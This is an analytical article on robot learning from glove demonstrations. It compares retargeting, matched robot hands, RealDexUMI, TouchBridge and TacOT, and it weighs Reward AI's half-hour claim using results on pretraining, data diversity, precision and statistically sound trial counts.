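The program looks for the joint angles within the robot's limits that minimize the sum of squared distances between matching human and robot fingertips. Most programs also penalize large changes from one moment to the next, so that the fingers don't jump between two equally good solutions. If the robot has fewer fingers than the person, the developer has to choose which human fingertips to match.

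The formula works well while the hand moves through empty space, where an error of 3 mm rarely matters. It can fail near an object because it doesn't account for contact.

Suppose someone picks up a bulb by pinching its metal base between thumb and index finger, and the robot can't reach both points exactly. In a loose pose, its index finger is in the right place but its thumb stops 3 mm short of the metal. In a shifted pose, both fingertips press on the base from opposite sides, but 3 mm too low. The squared distances add up to 3² = 9 for the loose pose and 3² + 3² = 18 for the shifted one, so the program chooses the loose pose and the robot can't pick up the bulb.

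*RealDexUMI* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when people wearing MANUS gloves controlled a robot hand through live retargeting. The operators could twist off a cap but did much worse at moving tea with tweezers, which requires a precise pinch. Exact positions aren't always enough either, as the dropped fruit in the TacPrint replay showed.

### Building the robot hand to match the glove

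Developers can avoid much of this trouble by building a robot hand that closely resembles a human hand. Genesis AI, a robotics company in San Carlos, California, did so for GENE-26.5, a robot model it introduced in May 2026. According to Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts GENE-26.5 and Human-Like Hand*, the robot hand is human-sized, with 20 degrees of freedom and 20 internal motors. i-SCOOP's *GENE 26.5 by Genesis AI brings dexterous robots into focus* adds that soft material covers the palm and fingers to make contact more like contact with skin.

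Genesis AI's glove has a touch-sensing electronic skin. The company describes a "1:1:1 mapping" between the glove, the wearer's hand and the robot's hand. In the ideal case, each recorded finger joint corresponds to one robot joint and each patch of the glove to a patch of the robot's skin, so the program has little left to convert.

The Robot Report's *Genesis AI introduces GENE-26.5 model for more dexterous robot manipulation* (2026) lists the tasks in the company's video, including cooking a 20-step meal, bundling wires, pipetting, solving a Rubik's Cube in mid-air and holding four objects in one hand. In internal tests, the glove collected data up to five times as efficiently as teleoperation. The training data also include video from the wearer's viewpoint and from the internet, and i-SCOOP puts the total at more than 200,000 hours.

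Chief executive Zhou Xian told reporters that most of the cooking steps succeeded about 90% to 95% of the time, according to Particle.news' *Genesis AI Debuts Robotic Model GENE-26.5*. Cracking an egg with one hand and moving chopped tomato on a knife succeeded only about 50% to 60% of the time. If a meal took 20 steps and each succeeded 95% of the time, independently and without retries, the robot would finish only about 36% of its meals (0.95²⁰).

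These results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the matching hand contributed. Even with a close match, each complex skill still needed hours of glove recordings and up to 30 minutes of trials on the robot, whereas OM-1 learns a task without any training on the robot.

Origami Robotics uses the same approach with its matching hand and glove, and Y Combinator reports that the company also worked on designing miniature motors. RoboHorizon's *Origami Robotics' 'Digital Twin' Glove Aims to Give AI Nimble Fingers* (2026) calls the hand and glove a near-perfect digital twin. How closely they match depends on who wears the glove, because adults' hands vary in length by several centimetres and a robot hand has a fixed size.

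Matching the hands also ties the recordings to one product. A factory that already owns 50 arms with two-jaw grippers would have to buy new hands or go back to retargeting.

### Recording with the robot's own hand

RealDexUMI removes the difference between human and robot hands by having the person do the task with the robot's hand. The wearable device weighs 680 g and includes a robot hand with six motors, a camera pointed into the grasp, touch sensors on the fingertips and a tracker. Only the robot's fingers touch the object. The wearer's fingers press small levers on the palm side, and each of six lever joints sets the position of one motor.

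The system records both the commanded position of each finger and the position it reaches. If the robot's fingers close on the 27 mm metal base of a bulb and the wearer keeps pressing, the command might drop to 23 mm while the base holds the measured gap at 27 mm. The 4 mm difference makes the motors squeeze. A policy that learned only the measured gap would command 27 mm, and the fingers would barely touch the bulb.

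The hand's movement through space needs a description that doesn't depend on the room. If T_t is the hand's position and orientation at moment t, written as a matrix, then the movement over the next k steps is

ΔT = T_t⁻¹ T_{t+k}

This expresses the movement relative to the hand's starting position and orientation, for example as 50 mm forwards and a quarter turn to the right. On the robot, the program calculates the target as T_target = T_now ΔT. Standard software for the particular arm then works out the joint angles.

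Xu and colleagues recorded 200 demonstrations for each of eight tasks and trained policies with ACT, an established method that predicts actions in chunks. They ran each policy 20 times on a Franka FR3 arm. They also trained some versions without touch data and others that learned the measured finger positions instead of the commands.

| Task | Full system | Without touch data | Measured positions as commands |
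|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cube in a cup | 100% | 90% | 65% |
| Grasping two objects in turn | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Inserting a plug | 85% | 45% | 30% |
| Twisting off a cap | 100% | 80% | 35% |
| Moving tea with tweezers | 80% | 55% | 20% |
| Putting a cube in a drawer | 85% | 70% | 45% |
| Moving an egg from its carton to a pot | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Scanning a package with two hands | 90% | 60% | 70% |
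| Average | 88.75% | 70% | 51.25% |

The last column matters especially for gloves, because a human hand has no motor commands to record. A glove that captured only finger positions would have roughly the same defect as the measured positions in this experiment, which lack information about how hard to squeeze. The Omnibody Hand also records force, and OM-1 outputs it, which could supply that information.

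The type of policy mattered as well. A diffusion policy averaged 63.75% on the same recordings, although Xu and colleagues didn't tune it thoroughly.

They then moved two of the trained policies to other arms without retraining. The three arms were a Franka with seven joints, a RealMan RM65 with six, and one seven-jointed arm of the two-armed PND Adam-U robot. The cube task succeeded in all 20 trials on each arm, and the drawer task succeeded in 17 trials on the Franka, 15 on the RealMan and 16 on the Adam-U. However, all three arms carried the hand from the recordings, so only the arm changed.

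This approach gives the cleanest data of the three, but the wearer can only do what six motors can do. Each person recording data also needs a robot hand. Because the camera sits in the hand, the policy has trouble with tasks that involve searching for an object or tracking progress.

### Converting the data with contact graphs

Some researchers leave the human and robot hands different and change the data. *TouchBridge* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used touch readings from a glove to improve retargeting. People wore MANUS gloves with an array of touch sensors on each fingertip, a camera on the head and one on each wrist. The robot had two arms and two 20-jointed hands, with the same type of touch sensor on its fingertips and wrist cameras in similar positions.

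While a finger moves freely, the program mainly matches its position, as in the usual formula. When the sensors detect contact, the program cuts the weight on position to 15% of its normal value, which gives the contact terms more influence.

One of those terms aligns the patch of fingertip that touches the object. If sensing point m on fingertip i is at r_im and has a reading of s_im, the centre of contact is

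μ_i = Σ_m s_im r_im / Σ_m s_im

If two points 4 mm apart have readings of 3 and 1, the centre is 1 mm from the point with the higher reading. The program tries to bring the same spot on the robot's fingertip to the same place in space, so the robot uses the same part of the finger as the person did.

The contact graph preserves the arrangement of the fingers. The program links every pair of fingertips that are touching something, including pairs on opposite hands. For a contact u at position z_u, it calculates

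δ_u = Σ_v a_uv (z_u − z_v)

The sum covers the contacts v linked to u. The weights a_uv add up to about 1 and are larger for nearby contacts and stronger touch readings. The program then penalizes Σ_u ‖δ_u^robot − δ_u^human‖², the change in this arrangement between the person and the robot.

In the bulb example there are two contacts, so each δ is the offset from one fingertip to the other. The loose pose changes that offset by 3 mm, which adds 9 for each contact. The shifted pose adds nothing. If position and arrangement had equal weight, the totals would be 9 + 18 = 27 for the loose pose and 18 for the shifted pose, so the robot would choose the shifted pose and keep its grip.

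The real program gives the graph a smaller weight and combines it with the other contact terms. One of those terms makes the robot squeeze by placing the target up to 10 mm beyond the object's surface when the touch readings are strong. The program can also change the position of the robot's palm, because a different hand may need its palm somewhere else to put the fingertips in the right place.

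To deal with the difference in appearance, software cuts the person's hands and equipment out of the head camera's video, fills in the background and draws the robot in their place. The wrist cameras' images stay unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues used 60 demonstrations per task to adapt GR00T N1.7, a pretrained robot model. The tasks were turning a page, screwing in a bulb until it lit up, squeezing ketchup along a baguette, and moving a fragile egg roll to a plate. They tested each policy 20 times per task. They compared their conversion with two others that don't use touch. DexPilot matches the relative positions of points on the hand, and UniDex matches fingertips after someone manually adjusts the palm's position. They also trained policies on 60 teleoperated demonstrations per task.

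| Training data | Average success | Contact error |
|---|---|---|
| Human recordings converted by TouchBridge | 72.5% | 4.7 mm |
| Human recordings converted by DexPilot | 47.5% | 6.4 mm |
| Human recordings converted by UniDex | 30% | 7.7 mm |
| Teleoperated demonstrations | 77.5% | not applicable |

The contact error is the average distance between the points where the person's and the robot's fingertips touched the object. The researchers measured it in simulation, for the egg roll only. Removing the contact graph raised the error from 4.7 to 6.7 mm, and removing the patch alignment raised it to 7.1 mm. Both errors are larger than DexPilot's, so TouchBridge's advantage seems to depend on using both components.

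Policies trained on teleoperated demonstrations succeeded in 62 of 80 trials, and those trained on converted human demonstrations in 58 of 80, too few trials to show a real difference. A successful teleoperated demonstration took 81.7 seconds to collect, compared with 11.7 seconds for a human one. When the robot replayed converted demonstrations from the same starting positions, it failed about one time in eight, so the conversion still loses something. The policies received no touch data, and the RealDexUMI results suggest that adding it might help.

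### Aligning the data with optimal transport

TacOT trains one policy on human and robot demonstrations together and teaches it which moments in the two sets correspond, rather than producing a robot version of each human movement. For each task, Li and colleagues used 200 human demonstrations and 60 teleoperated robot demonstrations.

They first convert the human and robot demonstrations to a common format. Twelve joint angles from the glove represent the robot hand's 12 joints, and the force along three axes at each of five fingertips gives 15 touch values. The program cuts the demonstrations into chunks and compares human chunks with robot chunks by dynamic time warping, which aligns two sequences that pass through the same stages at different speeds. It can hold one sequence still while the other advances, but it never changes the order of either. The distance between two chunks is the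 average mismatch along the best alignment.

The program calculates one distance for motion, D_a, and another for touch, D_c. It combines them, after bringing them to a similar scale, as

S = 0.7 D_a + 0.3 D_c

For each robot chunk, the human chunk with the lowest S in the current training batch becomes the preferred match.

Optimal transport then links the two sets as a whole. If each human chunk is a pile of sand and each robot chunk is a hole, P_ij is the amount of sand moved from pile i to hole j, and C_ij is the penalty for each unit moved. The method finds the amounts that fill every hole with the lowest total penalty, Σ P_ij C_ij. The penalty for each pair is the squared distance between the policy's internal representations of the two chunks, and the program cuts it by 90% for preferred matches. Training reduces the total penalty, which pulls the representations of matching moments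 together.

In a wiping task, for example, the hand might move above the board in one human chunk and press on it in another, with two similar robot chunks to match. The motions look alike, so before alignment the costs might be 0.5 for each correct pair and 0.4 for each wrong one. With half the sand in each pile, the correct pairing costs 0.5 in total and the wrong one 0.4. The discount lowers the cost of the correct pairing to 0.05, so training brings the human and robot pressing chunks closer together. The real method spreads each pile over several holes, because one robot movement can resemble several human ones.

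Li and colleagues tested the policies on placing a tissue, wiping marks away, putting an egg in a container and fitting a block into a slot, with 30 trials per task:

| Method | Tissue | Wiping | Egg | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 60% | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| Human and robot demonstrations mixed | 57% | 53% | 37% | 40% |
| MimicPlay, without touch | 47% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
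| EgoMimic, without touch | 67% | 60% | 37% | 43% |
| Optimal transport without preferred matches | 83% | 70% | 53% | 57% |
| Matches by motion, without touch | 80% | 77% | 43% | 50% |
| Matches by motion, touch as a policy input | 87% | 83% | 60% | 63% |
| TacOT | 93% | 83% | 73% | 80% |

Simply adding the human recordings didn't improve success on any task, and seems to have reduced it on the egg and the block. The recordings helped once the training linked them to the robot's. Using touch to match the two helped most with the egg and the block, where similar movements can involve very different forces.

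The human recordings also covered situations missing from the robot recordings. For example, the teleoperated demonstrations used only a rectangular block, while half of the human ones used a round block. With a round block, the policy trained on robot demonstrations alone failed in all 15 trials, and TacOT succeeded in 8.

But TacOT needs 60 teleoperated demonstrations for every task, and adding more consistently improved the results. It therefore saves only some of the robot time that Reward AI's system is meant to eliminate. Li and colleagues also tested it with only one robot hand.

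### OM-1's description of a grasp

Like TouchBridge, OM-1 is trained on recordings of people wearing a glove and needs no robot demonstrations. The two seem to differ mainly in when they adapt to a particular robot. TouchBridge converts the recordings into joint angles for one hand before training, so a different hand needs a new conversion and a newly adapted policy. OM-1 produces commands for motion, force and timing that don't refer to any robot's joints, and the control layer then fits them to each robot.

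RealDexUMI's policies are halfway between these two designs. Their description of the hand's movement works on any arm that can reach the required positions, but their finger commands work only on one six-motor hand.

A description that suits many robots can include only what those robots share. Darth Sahara reports a finger-distance input, and 元气补给占 gives seven degrees of freedom for the glove. Both details would fit a model that treats the hand much like a two-jaw gripper, but neither proves it. In such a model, a fingertip gap of 27 mm becomes a jaw opening of 27 mm, and "close now, with 6 newtons" is a complete instruction for a gripper.

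If that inference is right, the description could not capture any skill that depends on moving the fingers separately. When someone rolls a bulb between thumb and fingers, the distance between them stays near 60 mm and the hand hardly moves, so the recorded movement would be almost the same as for holding the bulb still. The images and touch signals would show the bulb turning, but the output could not specify how the fingers should turn it. Holding one object with the ring and little fingers while picking up another with the thumb and index finger would require at least two distances.

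People can sometimes work around this by changing how they demonstrate a task. A wearer who knows the robot has two jaws can keep their fingers still and turn the bulb with their wrist. If the bulb needs three full turns and the wrist covers 120 degrees at a time, that takes nine grasps. This is slower than using the fingers, but a gripper can copy every part of it.

### Changing the arm and changing the hand

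Transferring a skill is easier between two arms with similar grippers, because the gripper's path, how wide its jaws open and the force it applies can stay the same. Only the arm's joints have to move differently. RealDexUMI's three arms are an example, though they use a robot hand instead of a gripper. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes Dream-1, a model released in October that can control an unfamiliar two-armed robot without further training or demonstrations from that robot, as long as it has parallel grippers.

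Even this kind of transfer can benefit from data recorded on robots. After pretraining, Xiaomi added robot data, including more than 7,200 hours from its own robots, partly to adapt the model to real robot bodies.

Transfer between a gripper and a five-fingered hand is harder, and the difficulty depends on the direction. A hand can copy a gripper by pinching with its thumb and one finger, which transfers the skill but leaves the other fingers unused. A gripper can copy a hand only when the task doesn't need the extra fingers. To roll a bulb, the gripper's policy would have to find another method, such as turning the wrist and regrasping, that may not appear in any demonstration.

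Darth Sahara writes that OM-1 works with robots ranging from industrial arms to humanoids. According to the caption of a Reward AI illustration that Дорошенко reproduces, the model generates actions at human speed for different robot bodies. Neither journalist reports which end effectors the robots used, the success rate on each robot, or how the training deals with images of a gloved hand. An industrial arm and a humanoid can use the same two-jaw gripper, so these accounts of transfer between robot bodies don't establish that a skill OM-1 performs with a gripper also works with a five-fingered hand, or that the extra fingers would help.

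## What thirty minutes of demonstrations can teach

If someone takes 15 seconds to plug in a network cable and 5 seconds to put everything back, they can record 90 demonstrations in half an hour. A two-minute task allows at most 15, or 12 if each reset takes 30 seconds. Darth Sahara reports that Reward AI's figure of under 30 minutes includes long sequences, so it applies to both kinds of task, but OM-1 would have far fewer examples of the longer one.

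It's also unclear what the half hour includes. Darth Sahara writes of less than 30 minutes of recordings, which may count only the time when the glove is recording. Дорошенко's headline is about teaching robots in 30 minutes, which sounds more like the whole process. If resets don't count, a person could record 120 demonstrations of the cable task in 30 minutes of recordings, but would need 40 minutes in total.

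Failed takes reduce the number of usable demonstrations. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes a large experiment with handheld grippers in which about 90% of the demonstrations were usable, because the camera tracking sometimes failed. At that rate, 81 of the 90 cable demonstrations would be usable. The wearer also needs time to put on the glove and set up any separate equipment, such as the magnetic transmitter.

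Training the model on a computer can then take much longer than recording the demonstrations. One example is the RBK-100, a kit with two small arms, cameras and a mini PC that the hardware maker ASRock Industrial announced in November. According to GeekRadar's *ASRock’s robotics kit spends 28 demonstrations on one red cube* (2026), the operator in the manual's first lesson moves a red cube 30 times and discards two of the recordings. In the other 28, the cube starts at different positions on a mat and ends in the same marked area.

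The 30 recordings would take ten minutes at 20 seconds each. ASRock estimates that training on the mini PC then takes 7 hours with ACT, the method that worked best on the RealDexUMI recordings, or about 36 hours with π0.5, a large pretrained model from Physical Intelligence. Training would be much faster on a data-centre processor, but a factory that wants a new skill by the afternoon would still have to allow time for it.

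The ASRock lesson also shows how narrow a quickly learned task can be. The cube, the cameras and the work surface never change, so the 28 recordings provide little information about handling a blue cup or working with a camera in another place.

Reward AI has not published how many demonstrations it used for each task, how long training took, how many takes it discarded or how often the robot succeeded.

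### Pretraining and the data for a new task

OM-1 needs no earlier training on the robot, but it may have had a lot of pretraining on recordings of people. A model that has already trained on thousands of plugs and sockets only has to learn what is particular to the new task from the 90 demonstrations, while a model with no pretraining also has to learn from them what a plug looks like.

Three companies have released figures on both kinds of data:

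| Model | Pretraining | Data for each new task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 hours, from wearable pincers | About 1 hour, from robots | 99% average success |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 hours, from handheld grippers | About 9 hours on average | 75% average success |
| DYNA-2 | Over 1 million hours of human video | Up to 10 hours, from robots | 53% average score |
| OM-1 | Unpublished | Under 30 minutes, from the glove | Unpublished |

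Each company chose its own tasks, so the results in the last column can't be used to rank the models. Comparisons within each company are more useful.

Generalist's average for GEN-1 covers servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Without pretraining, a version of its previous model, GEN-0, succeeded 2%, 13% and 42% of the time on these tasks, an average of 19%. With pretraining, GEN-0 averaged 64%. That 45-point gain is probably the cleanest measure of pretraining's contribution. The further rise to GEN-1's 99% came from a combination of more data and computing power, better algorithms and learning from experience on the robot.

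GEN-1's hour of data also differs in kind from OM-1's. Generalist's data for a new task come from the robot, so they show the model how that robot moves as well as what the task is.

Figures in minutes can also leave out hours of earlier recording. A developer named Castellanos told The Robot Report that her team needed only 4 to 80 minutes of robot data for each task. The team had first recorded people doing the task for 2 to 80 hours.

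Xiaomi tested its model on four new tasks: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing boxes. It used 36 hours of data in total, and the comparison model, π0.5, succeeded 40% of the time with the same data. Refilling the printer required the robot to handle loose sheets of paper, and it succeeded in only 7 of 10 trials even with 10.3 hours of data, about 20 times Reward AI's thirty minutes.

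Xiaomi also varied the amount of pretraining, using a 20,000-hour portion of its data. It then gave every version the same further training, mostly on robot data, and tested each on four familiar tasks in unfamiliar places. The robot succeeded 26% of the time without the pretraining, 53% with 2,500 hours of it, and 75% with all 20,000 hours. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added only 6 points, so each further gain takes much more data.

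DYNA-2 is the most extreme case. In a corrected press release from August, Dyna Robotics (2026) says it pretrained the model on more than a million hours of first-person human video and no robot data. The company says that a few hours of further training adapt the model to a new task, and that 13 minutes of data were enough to teach two five-fingered robot hands to twist open a bottle cap.

The bottle cap task is less impressive support for the half-hour figure than it sounds. The newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* points out that Dyna's technical report lists roughly 10 minutes of demonstrations, not 13. The robot scored only 50% on the task, according to the technical report. With 1,000 hours of pretraining instead of a million, it scored 10% after the same 10 minutes.

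Dyna's average score across all 14 tasks was 20% after 1,000 hours of pretraining, 28% after 10,000, 45% after 100,000 and 53% after a million. The press release highlights a rise from 20% to 80–90% in manufacturing, but according to the newsletter, that result comes from a single task.

Individual tasks can improve much more suddenly than the average. Turning a key in a lockbox scored 0% at every level of pretraining up to 100,000 hours, then 90% at a million. So a developer can't easily predict whether half an hour of demonstrations will be enough for a particular task. Someone who tried the lockbox after 100,000 hours of pretraining might reasonably have concluded that the task needed a different method.

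The benefit also seems to carry over to new places. At a customer's site that neither model had trained on, 87% of DYNA-2's work passed the quality check, compared with 46% of its predecessor's. NVIDIA found a similar trend on a smaller scale in its EgoScale project, where robots completed more of their tasks as pretraining on human video grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

The published result closest to Reward AI's may be TouchBridge, which adapted a pretrained model with glove recordings of short tasks. Collecting 60 demonstrations of each task took under 12 minutes, and the robot then succeeded in nearly three-quarters of trials. At that pace, half an hour would produce about 150 demonstrations, while teleoperation would produce about 22.

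Half an hour of demonstrations with a glove is plausibly enough to teach a model a short task if the model has had substantial pretraining. It is less plausible for a task such as refilling a printer.

### A robot arm with no demonstrations

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can control a robot without demonstrations of the task. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how OpenAI employee Thijs Simonian connected the model to a cheap robot arm, gave it brushes and a reference image, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams considered the fifth attempt astonishingly good.

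Earlier language models usually gave high-level instructions, such as "pick up the rag", and left the movement to another program. Astra instead specifies the positions the gripper should move to. It was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialized models such as π0.5. But even the best model on that benchmark in Xiaomi's July comparison, which was Xiaomi's own, succeeded on only 13.9% of attempts in simulation.

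Painting suits Astra because the canvas stays still while the model computes. Williams reports that Astra pauses for seconds at a time before its next movement. If a network plug starts to slip in the gripper, it will fall long before the next command arrives. Astra is also too large to run on board a robot.

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes.

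If general models become fast enough, people may need few or no demonstrations for tasks that depend mainly on what the robot can see. Demonstrations with touch data would probably stay useful for longer.

### Why variety can matter more than repetition

In half an hour, the wearer could record the same cup on the same table 90 times, or record fewer demonstrations with different cups in different rooms.

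*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* compared these choices on two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad. The researchers recorded demonstrations in up to 32 places, with a different object in each, and tested the policies in eight new places with new objects. Performance kept improving as they added places and objects, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Adding demonstrations in the same places stopped helping at about 50 per place, whether they used 8, 16 or 32 places.

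A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the best angle for approaching a cup differs between places with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and one person's angle varies by 5 degrees between repetitions. If a policy just learned the average angle from M places with K demonstrations in each, its typical error in estimating the overall average would be

√(10²/M + 5²/(MK))

With 90 demonstrations in one place, the error is 10 degrees. More repetitions shrink only the second term, which is already tiny. With 10 demonstrations in each of nine places, the error falls to 3.4 degrees. A real policy also adjusts its angle to what the camera shows, but it can learn this only if the demonstrations include different scenes.

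Changing places uses up recording time. If each move takes 3 minutes, moving between six places takes 15 minutes and leaves time for only 45 demonstrations. The error in the example would then be 4.2 degrees, still less than half the error from 90 demonstrations in one place. Changing the object on the table is usually the quickest way to add variety, and much quicker than changing rooms. In the experiments, policies also adapted to new objects more easily than to new places.

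To test their advice, the researchers recorded two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon, with 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. In new places and with new objects, the robot succeeded 87.5% of the time with towels and 90% with chargers. Unplugging a charger is similar to unplugging a network cable, one of the tasks in Reward AI's video, although a charger has no clip to press.

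However, 1,600 demonstrations at 20 seconds each take almost nine hours, about 18 times Reward AI's figure. The researchers' formula predicts that raising the mouse task's score from 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1 would take 1,191 combinations of place and object, up from 32. At 50 demonstrations each, that would be about 330 hours of recording.

Pretraining can replace some of this variety, because the model has already trained on many rooms and objects. Even in the 2024 experiments, the part of the policy that processed images was pretrained on ordinary pictures. When the researchers trained that part from scratch, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

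Later work mostly supports the emphasis on variety. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which introduces a large collection of first-person work videos, cites an experiment with π0.5 in which developers increased the training locations from 3 to 104 but kept the amount of data fixed. The robot generally did better in unfamiliar homes as the number of locations grew. With 104 locations, it did almost as well as a model trained in the test homes. DreamZero, the model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), learned from varied robot data without many repetitions of each task, and adapted to new tasks and places more than twice as well as comparable models.

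*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the most consistent finding in research on robot data is that diversity matters more than volume. It also concludes that broad pretraining is useful mainly because it reduces the resources needed to learn new tasks, which fits the results from Xiaomi and Dyna.

But not every kind of variety helps. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that differences between the people who record the demonstrations can interfere with training. If one person plugs in a cable quickly and another slowly, the policy is trained on two different actions for almost the same image. Removing the differences in speed significantly improved the policies. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) found that variety in the paths people take helps up to a point and then does harm.

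This suggests that during half an hour with a glove, one person should use a consistent method while changing the objects, their starting positions and, if possible, the surroundings. But if the robot will always work at the same bench, the wearer can spend the whole half hour there and vary only what will vary on the job.

### How much data a tight fit needs

Precision can be expensive even when nothing else changes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 policies in simulation. One task was to put a square peg into a hole with a clearance of between 4 and 10 mm. They found that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate follows

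log N = m/(P − c) + n

where P is the clearance and m and n are constants. The constant c is the tightest clearance the system can manage, 2.35 mm in this case. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit, and so does the amount of data.

The fitted numbers in the paper agree with each other if the logarithm has base 2. With that base, a 50% success rate takes about 430 demonstrations at a clearance of 10 mm, about 1,900 at 5 mm and about 7,300 at 4 mm. Collecting 7,300 demonstrations at 20 seconds each would take 40 hours. By this formula, 90 demonstrations wouldn't be enough for a 50% success rate even with the loosest hole.

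The formula doesn't necessarily rule out learning to insert a network plug in half an hour, even though the plug has much less clearance than any of these pegs, because c depends on the whole system. Xu and colleagues lowered c either by adding a wrist camera or by using better demonstrations. Their policies had no robot pretraining or touch data, and the researchers trained only one policy for each combination of clearance and data.

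Physical robots have done better with less data. RealDexUMI's policy inserted a plug in most trials after learning from 200 demonstrations, or a little over an hour of recording at 20 seconds each. Touch data nearly doubled its success rate. The survey *Physical AI* notes that better sensing can help more than additional demonstrations for some tasks. If OM-1 can learn tight insertions from half an hour of demonstrations, touch is probably a large part of the reason.

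### How many trials a test needs

A test of OM-1 needs enough trials to distinguish reliability from luck. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the robot succeeds 20 times in a row with probability p²⁰. For p = 0.86, that probability is about 5%. Twenty successes in 20 trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot's success rate is at least about 86%.

*Physical AI* (2026), a different survey whose title begins the same way, gives the limit as 83.2%. It uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end.

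Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. One failure raises the requirement to about 470. Running 300 trials takes an hour and 40 minutes for a 20-second task, which is practical, but ten hours for a two-minute task.

Many published tests are much smaller. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists 95% intervals for tests with ten trials. On Xiaomi's printer task, its model succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%. The best comparison model succeeded twice, which is compatible with 6% to 51%, so the two ranges overlap. Xiaomi's averages are more convincing because they combine 40 trials per model. Xiaomi's model had 30 successes, giving an interval of about 60% to 86%, which does not overlap with the 26% to 55% for π0.5's 16 successes.

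Generalist's long runs are stronger evidence. GEN-1 folded T-shirts 86 times in a row without human help, which a robot with a 99% success rate would do 42% of the time. It also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. A robot with a 99% success rate would have about a one in 70 million chance of doing that, so GEN-1's success rate at packing blocks must be higher than 99%, even if Generalist chose its best run. But "without human help" can include drops that the robot corrected itself, and a customer may care about those if they damage the product.

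Comparing two systems takes more trials than testing one. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. The policy with the lower score still had an 11% chance of being the better one. The survey with the 83.2% figure estimates that researchers need about 356 trials for each policy to reliably distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%.

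Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials needed. A robot that aligns the plug but fails to push it in gets some credit, so each trial provides more information than a pass or fail. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a case in which researchers established a difference with 18 graded trials instead of 80 pass-or-fail ones. Buyers will still want the success rate, because a plug that is only nearly inserted doesn't carry data.

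### A test of the half-hour figure

In a fair test, people outside Reward AI could choose the tasks before anyone records a demonstration. Four tasks would cover a useful range: putting a cup on a shelf, plugging in a network cable, folding a towel and packing a box in ten steps. For each task, someone wearing the glove would have 30 minutes to record demonstrations, including resets and failed takes. The testers would record setup and training times separately.

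The testers would then give the robot cups, cables, towels and boxes that weren't in the recordings, some of them in a different room. They would run the same trained model on at least three robots, such as an industrial arm, a humanoid with the same type of gripper and a robot with a five-fingered hand. The third robot would test whether the model transfers to a different kind of hand, which changing only the arm can't show.

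*RoboLab* (2026), a robot benchmark, recommends running at least 100 trials of a task before drawing conclusions about it. With 100 trials, the measured success rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way for a robot that succeeds half the time, and by about 6 points for one that succeeds 90% of the time. Testing four tasks on three robots would then take 1,200 trials, or 15 hours of robot time at 45 seconds each, which is a modest amount of work for a company that wants to sell the system to factories.

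The 100 trials shouldn't all depend on one recording session. A wearer might have a good half hour, which would improve every trial of the resulting policy. Suppose the testers use five wearers, train a policy from each session and run each policy 20 times. If the correlation between trials of the same policy is 0.1, the 100 trials contain only as much information as 100/(1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 34 independent trials. Running a single policy 100 times would provide only about as much information as nine.

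The testers should also train OM-1 on 5, 10 and 20 minutes of each recording. If success levels off after 10 minutes, most of the skill probably comes from pretraining, and a customer could record less. If success is still rising steeply at 30 minutes, the half-hour limit is making the robot less reliable, and a customer might gladly record for two hours. Training another pretrained model on the same recordings would show how much of the result is due to OM-1 rather than to the glove. To keep these comparisons fair, the testers should switch between policies in random order and start each one from the same object positions, as *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* did.

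The ten-step box would be the hardest part of the test. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, the robot packs the whole box only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Compounding errors would lower that further by making the later steps harder. To pack 95% of the boxes, the robot would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

Retries could change this a lot. If the robot detects each failure and can retry the step once with the same chance of success, each step works 99.75% of the time and the whole box 97.5% of the time. The testers should therefore count retries separately and include some failures that the robot can't fix by repeating the step, such as a cup that has rolled off the table. A person can record at most 15 demonstrations of a two-minute task in half an hour, which leaves little time to show the robot how to recover from such failures.
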